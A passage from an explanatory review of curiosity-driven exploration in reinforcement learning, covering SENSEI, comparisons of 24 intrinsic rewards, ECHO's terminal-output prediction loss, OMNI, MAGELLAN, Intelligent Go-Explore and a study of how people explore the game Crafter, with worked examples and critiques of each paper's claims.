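$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &\sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) && \text{summarise the current image } o_t \\
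h_{t+1} &= f(h_t, z_t, a_t) && \text{update the memory after action } a_t \\
\hat z_{t+1} &\sim p(\hat z_{t+1} \mid h_{t+1}) && \text{guess the next summary without an image}
\end{aligned}
$$

To imagine a future, the agent skips the first line and feeds its own guesses back into the second. This takes few resources, even over many steps, because the agent doesn't have to act in the real environment or the simulator.

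The reward network from the previous stage can't score imagined states, because it needs an image and these states are only lists of numbers. Sancaktar and colleagues therefore added an output to the world model that predicts the semantic reward, $\hat r^{\text{sem}}$, directly from $h_t$ and $z_t$. Turning each imagined state back into an image would be slow, and the images could be blurred or contain objects that are not there. The new output is trained on the real semantic rewards the agent receives whenever it acts. The agent can then compare imagined futures by how interesting they would be.

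SENSEI measures uncertainty with an ensemble of eight small networks, as in Plan2Explore. The uncertainty reward, $r^{\text{dis}}$, is their disagreement about the next summary. It serves the same purpose as Motif's message count, because it falls as the agent repeats an action, but nobody has to define what counts as the same event.

### When to go and when to explore

The simplest way to combine the two rewards would be to add them with fixed weights. Sancaktar and colleagues thought the right balance depended on where the agent was. In a dull place it should look for something interesting, and once it has found something, it should try out things whose results it can't predict. They took the idea from Go-Explore, an earlier algorithm that first returns to a promising state and then explores from it. The reward is

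$$
r_t = \begin{cases}
\alpha^{\text{go}}\, \hat r^{\text{sem}}_t + \beta^{\text{go}}\, r^{\text{dis}}_t & \text{if } \hat r^{\text{sem}}_t < Q \\
\alpha^{\text{explore}}\, \hat r^{\text{sem}}_t + \beta^{\text{explore}}\, r^{\text{dis}}_t & \text{if } \hat r^{\text{sem}}_t \ge Q
\end{cases}
$$

The threshold $Q$ is a quantile of recent predictions. In the MiniHack tasks it was the 90th percentile, so only the most interesting tenth of states counted as places to explore. The threshold changes as the agent improves, so a room that exceeded it early in training can fall below it later.

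In MiniHack's KeyRoom task, the weights were $\alpha^{\text{go}} = 1$ and $\beta^{\text{go}} = 0.1$ below the threshold, and $\alpha^{\text{explore}} = 0.3$ and $\beta^{\text{explore}} = 1$ above it. Suppose that $Q$ is 0.8 and that the agent is equally uncertain in two places, on an empty patch of floor and beside a locked door while holding the key.

| | Empty floor | Locked door, with the key |
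|---|---|---|
| Predicted semantic reward | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mode | go | explore |
| Total reward | 1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.3 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.80 |
| Gain from 0.1 more interestingness | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Gain from 0.1 more disagreement | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Interestingness counts ten times as much as uncertainty on the empty floor, but only about a third as much at the door. At the door, the agent therefore gains more by trying an untested action, such as using the key, than by finding a slightly better place to stand.

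The same arithmetic has the odd consequence that, on paper, an agent with nothing left to learn gets more reward just below the interestingness threshold than above it. If the agent stays at the door until it can predict everything there, and disagreement drops to 0.05, its reward falls to 0.35, which is the intended boredom. But a state just under the threshold, with interestingness 0.79 and the same low disagreement, would give a reward of about 0.80. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice, because the threshold keeps moving and the agent's networks seldom stop learning entirely.

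Sancaktar and colleagues compared the switching rule with fixed weights in Robodesk. None of the six fixed-weight settings they tried beat the switching rule or consistently matched it. With a large fixed weight on interestingness, the arm interacted mostly with the drawer, the buttons and one block. The switching rule has more parameters to tune, but all four versions they tested did at least as well as Plan2Explore.

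### Keys and chests in MiniHack

The researchers tested two MiniHack tasks, with ten random seeds for each method. In KeyRoom, the agent has to fetch a key in a large room and unlock a smaller one that contains the exit. In KeyChest, it has to find a key in one room of a maze and a chest in another, then open the chest. During exploration, the agents had no information about either task and received no reward for completing it.

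The semantic reward jumped just before the agent picked up the key and rose further when the agent reached the door or the chest with it. Over 500,000 steps, SENSEI agents picked up keys, opened locked doors and reached the chest with the key more often than Plan2Explore agents did. They also completed both tasks more often, even though they had not been given either task.

Without the uncertainty term, the agents relied on GPT-4's judgements alone. In KeyRoom they often picked up the key, but then explored too little to find the door and the exit. In KeyChest they carried the key to the chest and stayed near it. Opening the chest would have ended the episode and stopped the reward for being somewhere interesting, so they had no reason to open it. As with Motif when its reward had no count, the language model's judgements needed a conventional novelty signal to be of much use.

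### Robodesk, and where the judgements came from

Robodesk is harder because the agent controls the arm through five continuous numbers and sees only an image. Sancaktar and colleagues compared SENSEI, Plan2Explore and RND over a million steps with three seeds each, which is few for behaviour this variable.

SENSEI agents moved most of the objects more often on average than agents trained with RND or Plan2Explore. RND agents mainly moved the arm around the middle of the picture, where the buttons are, and mostly hit those. Plan2Explore agents stretched the arm, which could move the sliding cabinet or push a block off the table, and they often completed the task of opening the cabinet fully this way. SENSEI agents collected more of the benchmark's task rewards in most tasks, but some of these rewards also came from luck. The bin was barely visible to the camera, and objects landed in it when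 the arm happened to knock them off the table.

The researchers then removed their own description of what was interesting. Instead, they showed GPT-4 one image of the desk, asked it to describe the scene and say which behaviours would be worth exploring, and used its answer as context for all the comparisons. GPT-4's suggestions included grasping and moving objects, pressing buttons and learning sequences of actions. Agents trained on these comparisons touched the relevant objects about as often as before, and more often overall than Plan2Explore or RND agents.

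This is good evidence that GPT-4 can supply the notion of interestingness itself. Sancaktar and colleagues conclude that the step can be fully automated, which goes a little too far because they used a hand-written rule to select the 200,000 Robodesk pairs. The rule read object positions directly from the simulator to ensure that the pairs contained clear contrasts. They expect that a larger random sample would make the rule unnecessary, which is plausible, but a random sample of arm-stretching would contain many pairs in which neither image is clearly more interesting.

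The same hand-written rule served as a benchmark for GPT-4. Agents handled more objects with the rule's judgments than with GPT-4's, so GPT-4's errors were hurting the agents' performance. Better vision-language models should close part of that gap.

The first batch of experience also affected what the agents explored. With data from Plan2Explore and judgements from the rule, agents concentrated on the cabinet and the upright block, the objects that the stretching arm had been hitting. With data from another curiosity method, which had access to the objects' exact positions, they spent more time on the ball, the flat block and the drawer. SENSEI thus amplifies whatever the first explorer happened to do. A language model can rank an open drawer above a closed one only if the data includes images of an open drawer. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest running the process in rounds, sending each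 generation's experience back to the language model for new judgements.

### Learning a task afterwards

Exploring without a task is meant to make later tasks faster to learn. In MiniHack, the researchers took the world model SENSEI had learned in 500,000 steps of exploration and trained a new policy on the task's reward. They compared this with the same procedure starting from Plan2Explore's world model, with DreamerV3 trained from scratch, and with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns no world model. They again used ten seeds.

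Agents that started from SENSEI's world model learned both tasks fastest. Those that started from Plan2Explore's world model did not consistently learn faster than agents that started from scratch. This is probably because SENSEI agents had opened more doors and chests, so their world models were trained on more examples of what happens when an agent uses a key on a lock.

PPO needed more than 20 million steps to solve KeyRoom consistently, and Sancaktar and colleagues report that SENSEI needed roughly two orders of magnitude fewer. That would be about 200,000 steps, which is fewer than the 500,000 the agent had already spent exploring, so the figure evidently excludes exploration. Including those steps, and the 500,000 steps of Plan2Explore experience that GPT-4 annotated, reduces SENSEI's advantage to a factor of about 17. The comparison with Plan2Explore has the same flaw on a smaller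 scale, because SENSEI used twice as much experience in total.

The result still matters because an agent could use one world model for many tasks and explore only once. But in these tests each world model served a single task, in the same kind of level that the agent had explored. The agent adapted to a new goal in familiar surroundings, which is easier than adapting to unfamiliar ones.

### Twenty-four curiosity signals in the same agent

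SENSEI beat Plan2Explore, but Plan2Explore is only one way to build a world model through curiosity. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards to find which produce world models that help with later tasks. All their networks started untrained, so none is a foundation model, and none of the rewards uses a language model's judgement. The comparison is still the best available guide to the part of a system like SENSEI that doesn't rely on a foundation model.

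The 24 rewards belong to three families. Nine are based on curiosity in the narrow sense, using prediction error, ensemble disagreement, learning progress and similar measures. Four belong to a family that Keller and colleagues call entropy, and reward the agent for reaching states unlike those it has stored in memory. Eleven reward competency, meaning that the agent's choices lead to reliably different outcomes. One of these gives the agent a random code at the start of each episode and rewards it if another network can predict the code from the agent's behaviour.

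Keller and colleagues put each reward into the same DreamerV3 agent and blocked it from influencing the world model directly, so a reward could improve the model only by changing what the agent observed. They also trained the world model in three ways. The standard version reconstructs the current image, a second predicts a compressed form of the next observation, and a third, R2-Dreamer, matches the model's internal state to a compressed form of the current observation.

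The tests covered 25 physics tasks, such as making a simulated body stand or walk, and Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and crafts tools. Agents explored for a million steps in the physics tasks and five million in Craftax. A smaller test used a robot arm in a kitchen.

In the zero-shot tests, the agent had to do a task it had never practised in the environment. While it explored, a separate network learned to predict the task's reward from the agent's experience. A task policy then trained on those predictions, using only experience simulated by the world model. In the 25 physics tasks, where agents sensed their own joints instead of seeing images, many of the intrinsic rewards produced policies as good as those of agents trained on the task itself. In Craftax, the best intrinsic reward reached 51% of the performance of agents trained on the task. Plain prediction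 error did very well there, but many entropy and competency rewards were no better than acting at random.

Experience gathered through curiosity also transferred better than experience collected for one particular task. Keller and colleagues let agents explore with a simulated two-legged walker in the environment for standing, then tested the resulting world models on walking and running. They compared these with a world model built from the experience of an agent trained to stand. Curiosity rewards gave the largest improvement over that model of the three families of rewards.

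### Adapting with a little practice

In the few-shot tests, agents kept their world model and stored experience but lost everything specific to a task, including the policy. They then practised a task for 200,000 steps with the walker or 500,000 in Craftax. Resetting the policy makes this a cleaner test of the world model than earlier experiments, in which a pretrained policy may have accounted for much of the performance.

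The best result came in Craftax from a reward called Never Give Up (NGU), which multiplies RND's novelty over the agent's whole lifetime by novelty within the current stretch of experience. After 500,000 steps of practice, the NGU agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from nothing. The agent that started from nothing needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8, so exploration had reduced the practice needed for that score by a factor of roughly six.

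That figure excludes the five million steps of exploration. With them included, the NGU agent took 5.5 million steps to reach the level the other agent reached in 3.1 million, so for a single task it would have been better to train directly. If a second task brought the same saving, exploration would barely reduce the total, from 6.2 million steps to six million. The argument for curiosity as pretraining therefore depends on reusing the exploration across tasks, as it does for SENSEI.

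Elaborate rewards often did worse than simple ones. The table gives the average gain over an agent that started from nothing and had the same amount of practice, as a percentage of a fully task-trained agent's score. The averages cover nine settings: the walker with joint sensors, the walker with images, and Craftax, each with the three kinds of world model.

| Simpler reward | Gain | More elaborate relative | Gain |
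|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in the world model's own features | 17.7% | ICM, which learns special features for the purpose | 12.8% |
| The same | 17.7% | C-TeC, which compares an action with a sampled future state | 0.8% |
| Ensemble disagreement, as in Plan2Explore | 19.8% | MAX, an ensemble of probabilistic predictions | 18.0% |
| The same | 19.8% | CIG, which accounts for what earlier steps would reveal | 10.7% |
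| RND | 20.1% | NGU | 23.8% |
| A version of APT, based on distance to stored states | −1.7% | Proto-RL, which also learns a set of prototype states | 25.8% |

ICM, the inverse-dynamics curiosity method of the 2018 study, learns its own features, which seem to be redundant when a good world model already supplies some. The exceptions are NGU and Proto-RL, which both add something the world model lacks. NGU adds a memory of what the agent has just seen.

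### Why no single reward wins

Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity is the strongest family overall and that the best individual method depends on the experiment. The second conclusion is safer, since the highest gain in the table belongs to Proto-RL, an entropy method, and the overall ranking used only the four best methods from each family, chosen after the results were in. This selection excluded the five weakest curiosity methods but no entropy methods, because there were only four.

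Some of the variation comes from what the agent senses. R2-Dreamer transferred well when the walker sensed its joints, but the version that reconstructs images was better for curiosity and entropy rewards when the walker had only a camera. Competency rewards lost most of their value with images, probably because it is much harder to estimate how strongly an action determines an outcome when the outcome is an image.

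The structure of the environment matters too. The physics of walking stays the same, so an agent that has fallen in enough different ways has learned most of what it needs. In Craftax, making a stone pickaxe requires a wooden pickaxe, a table and some stone, which take a long stretch of play to obtain. Keller and colleagues suggest that NGU does well there because it tracks novelty on two timescales. This fits the result, but they did not test it separately.

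Which method does best can depend on the measure. With the joint-sensing walker, RND reached the highest score after a fixed amount of practice, while ICM needed the fewest steps to reach a given score. In the kitchen, no agent trained with an intrinsic reward could open the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL ever succeeded with the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts.

In a further experiment, Keller and colleagues varied how long the new task policy trained in imagination before it acted in the real environment. For the walker, more imagined training improved both the first attempt and later learning. In Craftax, 50,000 updates improved the first attempt but slowed later learning, while 500,000 updates slowed later learning badly and did not improve the first attempt. Their explanation is that the world model was accurate about familiar situations but poor on the ones that lead to progress,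 so more training made the policy increasingly fixed in the behaviour it had already learned. A designer who chose the agent with the best first score could therefore end up with one that adapts less well.

Keller and colleagues leave pretrained visual models to future work, including whether prior knowledge would change which intrinsic reward is best. It might well, because SENSEI's ablation suggests that a language model's judgement guides the agent to the right region, where the novelty signal has a smaller role and a very simple reward could be enough.

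Curiosity-like rewards can also shape pretraining before there is any environment to explore. Levine (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained two networks together from random weights. One writes small programs, and the other predicts the bytes those programs output. The first earns reward for sequences at the limit of what the second can predict, so the material gets harder as the second improves. Neither network trained on natural data, yet the second network's predictions of such data improved steadily with longer training.

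### Choosing experience or learning from it

The command line suits this kind of learning for language models because every command produces text that a model can learn to predict. According to International Business Times UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), Induction Labs trained a world model of the terminal on experience the model had discovered for itself, using a method that produced up to five times more diverse states. The article also reports that the resulting model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a held-out terminal benchmark.

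It would be natural to credit the model's curiosity, but a method with no exploration bonus has also produced gains from terminal output. In the usual training of terminal agents, a model attempts a task several times, a checker scores each attempt, and an algorithm such as GRPO makes the commands from the better attempts more likely. What the terminal printed in reply, including error messages and file listings, serves only as context for the next command. If every attempt fails, the model learns almost nothing. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, in *ECHO*, added a second objective, which trains the model to predict the terminal's replies to its own commands. In outline, with $o_t$ for a piece of terminal output and $\lambda$ for a weight, the loss is

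$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(\text{commands}) \; - \; \lambda \sum_t \log p(o_t \mid \text{everything before it})$$

The second term is the surprisal of the output, which a surprise-seeking agent receives as a reward. ECHO instead trains the model's weights to reduce this surprisal, and the agent gets no reward for running commands whose results it cannot predict. A command that prints random numbers would waste some training, but the agent would not seek it out, so the noisy-TV problem does not arise.

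ECHO needs no extra attempts because the existing ones already contain the terminal's replies. On TerminalBench-2.0, a set of command-line tasks, it raised pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 2.70% with GRPO alone to 5.17% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 5.17% to 10.79% for the 14-billion version. These scores are low, but the relative gain is large for such a simple change. On other held-out terminal tasks, the 8-billion model trained with ECHO matched a version that had studied expert demonstrations before training with GRPO.

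In some settings, training on the prediction loss alone, without a checker, improved the models on kinds of tasks they had not trained on. Learning how the terminal responds evidently made them better at using it.

A curious agent that learns a world model can therefore improve because it gathers better experience, or simply because it learns to predict whatever experience it has. To credit curiosity, an experiment needs a comparison agent that does the same amount of predicting on experience gathered some other way. Keller and colleagues made this comparison by training identical world models on the experience of agents that acted at random. SENSEI's comparison with Plan2Explore comes close, apart from the extra experience. Induction Labs' model beat GPT-5.6 Sol, but that result compares a model trained specifically to predict terminals with a general-purpose one. An informative comparison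 would use a copy of Induction Labs' model trained on an equal quantity of terminal output from randomly chosen commands.

The choice of experience still matters with ECHO. In Shrivastava and colleagues' main experiments, the agents produced their terminal output while attempting tasks that people had chosen and that had a checker at the end. Without such tasks, an agent at a terminal would still need some way to decide what to type.

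## OMNI and Intelligent Go-Explore: a language model chooses what to explore

One solution is to let a language model choose what to explore. In *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), a language model picks the tasks that an agent practises. In *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024), it directs the whole search, including where to start and what to remember. Both systems guide the agent more directly than Motif and SENSEI, which turn a model's preferences into a reward and leave the agent to learn how to earn it.

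### Learnable but trivial tasks

Many training schedules prioritize tasks by learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate. An agent makes no progress on tasks it has mastered or on tasks far beyond its abilities, so these schedules concentrate training on the tasks in between. They also leave out tasks that depend on pure chance, because practice doesn't raise the agent's success rate on them.

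But the schedule does not ignore trivial tasks. Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent that spends its time rearranging silverware into slightly different patterns. Each new pattern takes some practice, so the agent's success rate rises and the schedule keeps assigning it silverware tasks. Earlier researchers tried to write formulas for interestingness, but agents trained on them tended to produce many outcomes that differed only superficially. Zhang and colleagues argue that people can usually recognise an interesting task without being able to define one, and that language models have learned some of this ability from human writing.

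### How OMNI picks the next task

OMNI combines two judgements, one about what the agent can learn and one about what is worth learning. To measure progress, *OMNI* tests the agent on every task at regular intervals and corrects each success rate for luck:

$$t_{\text{norm}} = \frac{t_{\text{eval}} - t_{\text{random}}}{1 - t_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $t_{\text{random}}$ is the success rate of an agent that acts at random. OMNI then keeps a running average of the corrected rate, $p_{\text{recent}}$, and a running average of that average, $p_{\text{gradual}}$, which changes more slowly. Learning progress is the gap between them after a further adjustment:

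$$LP = \big|f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}})\big|, \qquad f(p) = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.1}$$

The function $f$ gives more weight to changes at low success rates. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as 0.19, but a rise from 80% to 90% counts as only 0.015. Since the formula ignores the direction of the change, the agent also gets more practice on tasks it is forgetting.

OMNI standardises these numbers by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then passes them through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1, to get a weight for each task. OMNI gives GPT-3 a list of the tasks the agent does well, and GPT-3 labels the candidate tasks as interesting or not. OMNI multiplies the weight of each uninteresting task by 0.001, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

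The table works through a list of five tasks with invented success rates, for an agent that can already collect wood.

| Task | Success rate, gradual and recent | Learning progress | Chance of selection, progress alone | Interesting? | Chance of selection, OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 0.90, 0.90 | 0 | 11% | no | 0.03% |
| Collect 2 wood | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.05 | 17% | no | 0.04% |
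| Collect 3 wood | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.16 | 30% | no | 0.07% |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.19 | 32% | yes | 75% |
| Collect a diamond | 0, 0 | 0 | 11% | yes | 25% |

With learning progress alone, the agent spends nearly half its attempts on collecting two or three pieces of wood, compared with about one in a thousand with OMNI. OMNI also has the agent spend a quarter of its attempts on the diamond, despite having made no progress there, because the sigmoid gives every task some weight and GPT-3 labels tasks by how interesting they are, not how difficult.

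### Results in a survival game, a grid world and a kitchen

Zhang and colleagues first tested OMNI in Crafter, the simplified two-dimensional Minecraft on which Craftax builds. They removed the survival part of the game and chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe. They then added 90 "boring" tasks that required more of the same thing, and 1,023 imaginary tasks that the agent always failed. They also tested OMNI in BabyAI, a small world of rooms, keys and doors, with 1,364 sequences of up to five instructions.

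The third, AI2-THOR, is a simulated 3D kitchen. It had no fixed list of tasks; GPT-4 proposed new ones and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't pick up the apple. GPT-4 suggested picking up the knife, slicing the potato and finding the coffee machine.

The researchers compared OMNI with choosing tasks at random and with choosing them by learning progress alone. They ran each method ten times. A task counted as learned once its success rate reached 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60% in the kitchen. The figures are medians.

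| Measure | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter: tasks learned, of the 105 possible ones | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter: interesting tasks learned, of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter: average success at interesting tasks | 10% | 52% | 78% |
| BabyAI: tasks learned, of 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen: tasks learned | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI's agents also learned more of the boring tasks, although OMNI almost never assigned them. They probably learned these because making tools requires collecting the same materials several times. The BabyAI result is modest, since even OMNI's agents succeeded in only 0.75% of attempts, averaged over all tasks.

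The main Crafter test was easier for GPT-3 than it looks, because one of the three worked examples in the prompt labelled "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as uninteresting for an agent that could collect wood. The boring tasks in the test followed the same pattern, so a short rule that ignored the numbers could have identified them. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with an oracle that used their own labels, the agents performed about equally well. The experiment is strong evidence that filtering out trivial variants helps, but weaker evidence that GPT-3's choices match what people find interesting.

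Two more Crafter tests used different kinds of boring task, including synonyms such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", and OMNI again did better. In the kitchen test, GPT-4 received no examples. But the comparison agents trained on randomly generated tasks, which were mostly too hard, and the researchers tested agents only on tasks that had appeared in training. The score of 13 to 2 therefore partly reflects how achievable GPT-4's suggestions were.

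### From choosing tasks to inventing them

Two other systems from 2023 used language models to suggest goals. Du and colleagues' ELLM described the agent's situation in Crafter to a language model and rewarded the agent for achieving the goals the model suggested. According to Zhang and colleagues, OMNI differs by taking the agent's past successes into account. Wang and colleagues' Voyager had GPT-4 set itself a series of tasks in Minecraft and write programs to carry them out. Programs that worked were saved in a library of skills for reuse. Voyager depends on a ready-made set of commands for the game. OMNI's agents instead learn the basic actions by trial and error, which takes more computing but doesn't limit them to what such commands allow.

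*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended OMNI by having the language model write the environment as well as the task. If the model proposes crossing a bridge with moving segments, it also writes the code for the bridge, the reward for getting across and the rule that ends the attempt when the robot falls. The system then compares the new task with the most similar ones in an archive and discards it if it adds nothing interesting. Otherwise, a simulated robot trains on the task, and the result, whether success or failure, goes into the archive to guide later proposals.

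### MAGELLAN: predicting what the agent can learn

OMNI has to test the agent on every task to measure its progress, which would be far too slow with millions of tasks. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a language-model agent to predict its own progress instead. The agent was Flan-T5, a small model with 248 million parameters. A second copy of the model read a goal $g$ and estimated the probability $C(g)$ that the agent would achieve it. The researchers trained this copy on the results of recent attempts and kept its earlier versions, so they could estimate learning progress without extra tests:

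$$LP(g) = \big|C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g)\big|$$

The language model represents similar goals in similar ways, so an attempt at one goal also changes the estimates for its neighbours.

Gaven and colleagues tested this in a text game called Little-Zoo, where the agent needs water to grow plants, plants to raise herbivores and herbivores to raise carnivores. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because something was missing, and only 0.1% involved carnivores. Among the methods without expert help, only MAGELLAN produced agents that succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category after 500,000 attempts. A method that received the categories in advance, including one for all the impossible goals, learned faster.

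The researchers also measured adaptability by replacing all the goals with new ones partway through training. If the agent was making rapid progress on carnivores, MAGELLAN identified the new carnivore goals as worth practising and did as well as the method with expert categories. If the agent wasn't making progress on anything, the method with expert categories found new things to learn sooner than MAGELLAN did. MAGELLAN's predictions help an agent adapt to new examples of what it is already learning, but don't help it find a new kind of goal. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from such a small model and controlled game.

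### Go-Explore's archive

Choosing a good goal helps little if the agent can't return to where it left off. A conventional curious agent may find a promising corridor, wander elsewhere and forget the way back. Even if it remembers the way, its random exploratory actions may take it off course before it arrives.

Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, solves both problems by keeping an archive of the states it has reached. It repeatedly picks a promising state from the archive, returns to it, and takes random actions from there. To return, it either has the simulator restore the state or uses a policy trained to reach it. It adds any new states it finds to the archive, treating states as the same if, for example, their images look identical at low resolution.

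Go-Explore achieved superhuman scores in Atari games where other methods had failed, but it relied on rules written for each game. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of locked rooms, a state's novelty depended on factors such as the agent's location and how many keys it held, and someone had to know in advance that these mattered.

### Three decisions for the language model

Lu and colleagues replaced these rules with questions to GPT-4. The first question is where to go. GPT-4 receives the archive as a numbered list, along with a short description of the environment, and returns the number of the most promising state.

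GPT-4 then chooses the agent's actions one at a time, for ten steps in BabyAI. The prompt includes the actions already tried from that state, which helps GPT-4 avoid repeating them.

Afterwards, GPT-4 decides whether each new state is "interestingly new" and belongs in the archive. In larger environments, the system first adds every state, then prompts GPT-4 to remove those that no longer matter. GPT-4's weights do not change, so what the system learns is stored in the archive and the prompt.

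The Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, is a small example of these steps. Starting with 4, 9, 10 and 13, GPT-4 might subtract 4 from 10, leaving 6, 9 and 13, and add this state to the archive. If it later returns to this state, it can subtract 9 from 13 to leave 6 and 4, then multiply them to get 24.

### Results by environment

Intelligent Go-Explore solved each of 100 hard versions of this puzzle within 150 operations. It was 70.8% faster on average than depth-first search, a standard method that follows each line of play to its end before trying another. ReAct and Reflexion both stopped improving and fell behind depth-first search. ReAct has a language model reason in writing before each action, and Reflexion also has the model reflect on its previous attempt.

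In BabyAI, the system had only 250 steps for each task, but its success rate was the best or nearly the best in all five kinds of task. Its lead was largest in the hardest kind, putting one object next to another, where it succeeded 84% of the time. It also far outperformed GLAM, a language-model agent that had trained for 1.5 million steps. But ReAct did too, which suggests that GPT-4, rather than the archive, accounts for much of the advantage over GLAM.

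The last tests were three text games from a set called TextWorld. Intelligent Go-Explore succeeded in 92% of attempts at the Cooking Game, where the agent has to find ingredients and prepare a meal. In Coin Collector, a maze of rooms, it was the only method that found the coin, and it nearly always found the shortest path. GPT-4 did this by picking rooms with untried exits and removing finished rooms from consideration, much as a systematic search would.

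Lu and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI, put next to | Cooking Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100 | 84 | 92 |
| Random actions | 68 | 24 | 0 |
| Random choice of state | 96 | 48 | 76 |
| Every new state kept | 93 | 64 | 64 |
| All three changes together | 61 | 4 | 0 |
| No list of actions already tried | 33 | 72 | 72 |
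| Original Go-Explore, using visit counts | 38 | 4 | 0 |

GPT-4's choice of actions mattered most in the two longer games. Its choice of states and its filtering of the archive also helped, though the margins of error there were as large as 20 percentage points. Without the filter, the BabyAI archive grew to about eight times the size.

In the Game of 24, removing the simple list of actions already tried hurt the system's performance more than removing GPT-4 from all three decisions.

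The comparison with the original Go-Explore is less informative, because that algorithm was built for millions or billions of steps and here it had at most a few hundred. It also used only a general rule based on visit counts, without the game-specific rules behind its Atari scores. Lu and colleagues assumed that the simulator could restore any earlier state. If it can't, they suggest, an agent could train a policy to return to that state, or the prompt could show GPT-4 the path that first led to it.

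These results date from 2023 and 2024, and the models used are now several generations old. Lu and colleagues named NetHack as a future test because no agent could yet solve it. The GPT-5.6 agents that have since made progress on NetHack used a searchable log of past events, which serves some of the same purpose as the archive.

### How people explore Crafter

OMNI and Intelligent Go-Explore both assume that human interest is a good guide to exploration. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, partly tests this assumption, although it did not use a language model to judge what was interesting. The researchers let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play the game Crafter for up to 20 minutes, with no goal, score or explanation of how it worked. They also trained agents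 from scratch for a million steps each. Some agents earned an intrinsic reward for entropy or for information gain, and others earned an extrinsic reward for reaching the game's milestones, such as making a pickaxe.

The researchers counted the milestones each player reached and measured three kinds of exploration. Entropy is high when a player spreads their time over many different states. If $p(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$, it is

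$$H = -\sum_s p(s) \log p(s)$$

For information gain they used a simple stand-in based on counts. The first try of an action in a given state adds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and the tenth adds only about 0.10. Empowerment measures how much control a player has over what happens next. It is the largest possible mutual information between the player's action $A$ and the next state $S'$:

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s)$$

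If four actions reliably lead to four different results, empowerment is 2 bits. If none of them changes anything, it is 0.

Adults explored furthest, scoring higher than both kinds of curiosity-trained agent on every measure and higher than the children on every measure except breadth. Lidayan and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports that the agents needed more than a hundred times as many steps to reach similar performance. Agents rewarded for information gain did about as well as the children, except that they covered less of the map, and they scored higher than the entropy agents on most measures. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) likewise found that agents explored more thoroughly when rewarded for information gain than for novelty.

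Among adults, all three measures rose with the number of milestones reached. Among children, entropy and empowerment rose consistently with milestones, but information gain was only weakly linked to them. The preprint had reported no link between information gain and progress for people in general, so the result for adults is new in the journal version. The researchers suggest that a child can score highly on information gain by trying many actions that do nothing.

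These correlations don't establish that people explore well because they seek variety or control, since progress in the game may cause the high scores rather than result from them. For example, a player who makes a pickaxe has a new object in their inventory and can now mine stone, which automatically raises both entropy and empowerment. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that agents might benefit from seeking variety early and control later, but they did not train an agent to do this.

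The agents trained to increase entropy ended up with less of it, on the researchers' measure, than the other trained agents. That measure counted only what the player was facing, what they carried and whether their health or supplies had improved. The agents had to estimate entropy from the full view of the game, where a slightly different arrangement of trees counts as something new. People ignore such differences without being told to, and a pretrained model could give agents a similar sense of what matters.

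The children's self-talk offers tentative support for expressing goals in words. Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who more often voiced goals, such as "I need meat!", also reached more milestones per game (correlation 0.80). The result needs repeating with more children, and the more motivated explorers may simply have talked about their goals more.

Even if human curiosity is a good guide, a language model may imitate it poorly. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) compared adults and language models on a task where they tested objects to find out which ones activated a machine. Some of the best models worked out the rule almost as well as adults, but they often chose their tests less efficiently. Judging what is interesting and choosing an informative experiment appear to be separate skills, and Intelligent Go-Explore depends on both.

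### What a human prior can hide

A language model that chooses useful tasks in Crafter may choose poorly in other settings. People designed the game for other people, so the things that look useful usually are. In a laboratory, a valuable result may look dull or absurd, and a model trained on human writing could overlook it just as people have. OMNI would cut a task leading to that result to a thousandth of its normal weight, and Intelligent Go-Explore would leave the corresponding state out of its archive. The loss would be greatest where researchers most want help, because they are already likely to pursue ideas they find promising.

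Lu and colleagues reply in part that a model can recognise a discovery nobody could have predicted. The original Go-Explore could value only what its programmers had anticipated, such as collecting keys. GPT-4 judges each state after the agent has reached it, so the agent can return to a lucky find that nobody had anticipated.

This works for an unexpected discovery that is obviously striking once seen, but fails for one that still looks dull on inspection. The experiments didn't test for this failure, since the agents were looking for things like a coin or the number 24. A more informative test would put the only route to the goal behind something people would dismiss, then compare GPT-4's choices with those based on simple visit counts.

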